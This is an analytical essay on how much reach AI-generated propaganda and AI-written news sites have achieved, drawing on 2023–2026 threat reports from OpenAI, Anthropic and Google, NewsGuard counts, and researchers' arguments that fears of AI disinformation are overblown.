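DC Weekly's wide reach with the yacht story was unusual. In December 2023, the security company Recorded Future described Election Watch, a news site that a Russian group called Doppelganger had probably filled with AI-written articles. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* quotes a company analyst who called the site's reach "negligible". Social media posts linking to the group's articles each got a handful of views.

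AI companies have since published regular reports on the influence operations they find among their users. Many of these reports use the Breakout Scale, from the Brookings Institution, which rates an operation's spread from 1 to 6. A category 1 operation stayed on one platform, a category 2 operation used several without reaching real communities, and a category 4 operation reached mainstream media. In OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, no operation was rated above category 2, according to The Decoder.

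Some operations exposed in 2026 had a wider reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several Russian and Chinese cases from February, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds a fake research institute from August. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

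| Operation | What its operators produced with AI | Audience observed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of fake news sites run from France (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 sites | Little engagement from real people | 2 |
| Election platform in Malaysia (Anthropic) | Rewritten news, false dossiers and software for about 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of reaching real communities | 2 |
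| International Burke Institute, from Russia (OpenAI) | Posts promoting its website | Few views per post; some Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3, low end |
| Content for the Russian network Rybar (OpenAI) | Batches of social media posts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | 3, top end |
| Articles about African politics, from Russia (OpenAI) | Long commentaries, many signed by an invented academic | News websites in several African countries | 4, low end |
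| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, news stories and posts | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

The French network came closest to what OpenAI had feared in 2019. A digital advertising agency had a model write original stories and rewrite real ones, sometimes with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published them in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) promoted the articles. One day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found no evidence that the articles had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

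By contrast, the two operations in category 4 published through outlets that already had an audience. The invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", had at least 53 articles online, and the outlets that published him included a South African newspaper. The same operation's Facebook pages did much worse, with about 3,000 followers for one page and almost none for three new ones.

Staff and contractors of Russian state media also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write and translate material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Anthropic believes this let individuals produce the output of a trained editorial team. Some of the material reached television viewers, and one Telegram post that matched it had about 2,000 views. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025. Anthropic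 doesn't estimate whether the claims changed any votes.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists asked Google's models for help with articles, but that the group had not found the resulting content online. The group may have missed articles that were reworded before publication. It also saw no breakthrough in what propaganda campaigns could do.

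Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Russia again ran operations that used AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), citing *The New York Times*. The operations are evidence that the Kremlin still considered the method worth using, but not that the disinformation reached many voters.

These cases are not a representative sample. A company can only see how people use its own models, and Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. Anthropic also often stops operations before they can build an audience, so its cases may understate what they could have achieved.

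A model's refusal to help doesn't necessarily stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. But the most-viewed YouTube video OpenAI found from the campaign had four views.

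### News sites written by AI

Most AI-written news sites seem to have a commercial purpose. Many earn money from advertisements that automated systems place without checking the quality of the site. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found 49 AI-written sites in its first count in 2023, and iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reports that some published hundreds of articles a day. By March 2026 the count had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*.

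When text is cheap to produce, a false news site can profit from articles that hardly anyone reads, as long as it publishes enough of them. If advertisements earn $2 per 1,000 page views, for example, an article that costs $12 to write needs 6,000 views to break even, while one that costs a cent needs five.

NewsGuard counts a site only if a substantial part of its content clearly comes from AI, there is strong evidence that it has little human oversight, an average reader could mistake it for ordinary journalism, and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI. The evidence of poor oversight is often leftover chatbot messages, so the count is more likely to miss sites with careful operators.

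The count does not measure how many people visit the sites or how many of their articles are false. It also depends on how thoroughly NewsGuard searches. The Decoder reports that the number doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A doubling to 3,000 means an average of only about 125 new sites a month over that year, so growth accelerated, detection improved, or both. Detection may have improved because NewsGuard (2026) had just introduced a system that uses Pangram's detector to find such sites.

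### The case that the fear is overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation, argued in 2023 that fears about AI and false news were overblown. They pointed out that false news was already cheap and plentiful, yet most people saw little of it. A small group of committed partisans consumed most of it because it suited views they already held. The researchers argued that more supply would not create more demand, and that better writing would add little because these readers did not choose stories for how well they were written.

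Many of the operations exposed since then support this argument. Before September 2023, the operators of DC Weekly filled the site by copying and pasting. The International Burke Institute was still doing this in 2026. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies, sometimes credited to the wrong academic. The institute's operators used ChatGPT mostly to promote the site. One of the false claims that Sadeghi and colleagues list passed off a genuine 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein in custody as a picture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro after Maduro's capture in January 2026.

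The posts for Rybar are unusually good evidence that distribution matters more than text. A user generated seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the posts differed in wording, but such small differences are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

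Publishing more articles does little to make up for the lack of an audience. If each of the French network's 8,913 articles had had a one-in-1,000 chance of spreading widely, about nine should have done so, but Anthropic saw no sign that any had. DC Weekly's operators invented little more than a dozen stories, and several were widely shared. They also promoted the stories through social media and outlets in several other countries.

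### Replies to the sceptics

Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on fake accounts and convincing websites to distribute their text. But language models make some other methods only slightly cheaper, such as running a network of local agents and holding large public events. Both were part of a proposal for political interference in Africa that a Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to edit.

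Language models can also help run many accounts together, which goes beyond the astroturfing that Zelikman feared in 2019. GPT-2 could write the comments, but a person still had to invent and operate the accounts. The Malaysian platform automated much more of this work. Its software managed about 1,000 accounts, made them behave normally for a while before using them, and let operators set a target for artificial views. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

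Networks of fake accounts could matter even if few people read any single post, because readers, journalists or a platform's ranking software may mistake artificial activity for genuine interest. So far, the evidence shows that such networks can produce activity, but not that they can turn it into influence. The Malaysian operators claimed millions of views for one official on their dashboard, but Anthropic couldn't verify this, and the platform still rated only category 2. Matching the views of the most successful account in the Rybar batch would take more than 2,600 accounts like the least successful one, even if no two had the same readers. Large networks are also easier to notice. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

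A stronger reply to the sceptics is that some propagandists already have an audience and mainly need a steady supply of material in the right language, as Sputnik and Radio Lengo Songo did. The sceptics' argument applies better to new, obscure websites than to established media. Even at established outlets, the model mainly adds to propaganda that the audience was already receiving.

Chatbots may give obscure websites another way to spread false stories, by repeating them to people who never visit the sites. In 2024, NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites that used AI to generate content. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the chatbots debunked the story in 245 responses and declined to answer in 144, but in others they repeated it, without recognising sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda.

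This problem persisted in 2026. In April, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude on 20 Russian and Iranian falsehoods, using three prompts for each. Decode39, an Italian news site, reports that the share of prompts for which Claude cited Russian state-linked sources rose sharply from 4% of comparable prompts in seven earlier audits. Eleven sites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, had amplified one of the false claims, about Ukrainians dying while fleeing the draft. But a chatbot can cite a source to reject it, and in some prompts the testers posed as propagandists seeking help. The audit also did not measure how many ordinary users received such answers.

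### From articles to video and search answers

Much of the concern has shifted from the written articles that worried OpenAI in 2019 to images, video, audio and chatbots. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft had reported by September 2023 that AI-generated images from China were attracting more engagement from real users. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that another, Operation Overload, had apparently cloned journalists' voices and added the fake audio to genuine news reports. Viewers already trust these journalists, an advantage that an article by an invented reporter lacks. Chatbots and AI-written search answers can also restate a false claim to someone who has asked a sincere question. Written text still matters in both cases, because propagandists need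 scripts for their videos and a chatbot may base its answer on a page that no person reads.
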